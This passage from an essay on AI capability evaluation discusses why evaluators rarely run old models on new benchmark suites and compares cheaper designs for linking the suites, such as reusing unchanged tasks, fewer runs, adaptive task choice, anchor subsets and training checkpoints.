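Developers could remove much of the problem by keeping withdrawn models available to approved evaluators. A few thousand runs a year would need far less capacity than a public service. Developers would still have to maintain old software and security, and they would gain little from it.

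### Why evaluators skip the work

Deadlines are one reason. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers test models on aggressive commercial schedules, and that teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider the results before a release. An overlap run that takes weeks cannot fit into that time, but it can be started earlier, because it uses old models and needs only the new tasks to be ready. However, developers often discover that they need a new suite when a new model has just saturated the old one, so the overlap run coincides with the new model's pre-release testing.

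Evaluators also get little credit for testing old models. The Indian Express reports that AI companies try to outdo each other's time horizons, and a new estimate for GPT-4 does not help any of them do that. METR gives priority to evaluations that inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI, and testing a model that is about to be retired seldom does. People who make forecasts a year or two later benefit most from a good link, but they usually don't pay for the runs.

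A developer may also have commercial reasons to avoid the comparison. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that changing a benchmark can interrupt a leaderboard and undermine earlier claims. An overlap run would let the leaderboard continue, but it might show that an old result depended on leaked answers or generous grading.

An overlap run on closed models conflicts with keeping the new tasks secret, because it exposes them before any new model has taken them. At the hypothetical 2% leak risk per evaluation used earlier, testing five overlap models would add a risk of almost 10%. Choosing all five from one company would show the tasks to fewer people, but related models provide less independent information.

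Finally, no one requires evaluators to do this work. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no regulation required anyone to reassess whether a benchmark was still valid. The EU code now requires forecasts with stated uncertainties, but its forecasting rules do not mention how to link old and new tests. A developer can therefore mention the uncertainty from changing tests without measuring it.

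### Cheaper designs

An evaluator that lacks the resources for a full overlap run has several options. The figures below are based on METR's 1,000 runs per model, and the second row also uses the changes METR made to its January suite.

| Design | Runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five models on the whole new suite | 5,000 | Five to ten weeks of work |
| Five models on only the new and rewritten tasks | About 2,500 | Test conditions must stay the same |
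| Five models with two runs per task | About 1,700 | More chance variation |
| Two models close to withdrawal | About 2,000 | Often weak models |
| 25 tasks chosen for each of five models | 750 | Needs estimates of task difficulty |
| 30 old tasks added for each new model | 180 per new model | Old tasks can leak or become too easy |

The second design works because unchanged tasks do not have to be run again. About half of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite were carried over unchanged. An evaluator that had kept every result could reuse the old models' results on those tasks and run these models only on the other half, provided that the software and limits had stayed the same.

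Running each task fewer times saves more and loses little precision. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the mixed tasks succeed half the time. On 100 such tasks, going from six runs each to two raises the standard error of the success rate from 4.2 to 4.6 percentage points, if the tasks are a sample from all tasks of that length. If the evaluator cares only about those 100 tasks, the standard error is smaller but rises more, from 1.2 to 2.0 points. The money saved might be better spent on testing another model.

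An evaluator can test only the models close to withdrawal, since these can't be tested later. The others will still be available if a question arises about the link between suites. But models near withdrawal are usually old and may fail almost every task in a much harder suite. This design therefore suits small, frequent changes of suite better than large ones, and the evaluator should add at least one strong current model.

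With adaptive item choice, the evaluator gives each model tasks that it should solve about half the time. By the earlier formula for the standard error of log-odds, 25 such tasks provide as much information as 132 tasks that the model solves 95% of the time, so the evaluator also sends out fewer tasks.

Most hazard suites have too few results to estimate how hard each task is, but METR could use the time humans need for a task as a first guess at its difficulty. It could then pick tasks that take humans between a quarter and four times the model's expected time horizon. The evaluator must also report an estimated ability instead of the percentage of tasks passed, since percentages aren't comparable when each model has been given different tasks.

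The evaluator can keep a small anchor subset of perhaps 30 old tasks and give it to every new model along with the new suite. This does not require old models. At six runs per task, it adds 180 runs per new model. If a model solves 70% of the anchors, the standard error of its log-odds on them is about 0.40, counting each task once. That is equivalent to almost two and a half months of progress, but combining results from four new models would halve the error if they were independent. The evaluator should keep the anchors private and choose mostly hard ones, because strong models will soon solve the rest every time.

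Developers can also save versions of a model at several points in training and run them on both suites, which outside evaluators usually cannot do. These versions cover a range of ability, and because they remain under the developer's control, testing them does not expose private tasks to another company. They may share the same strengths because they all come from one training run, so the developer should check the link between the suites with at least one unrelated model.
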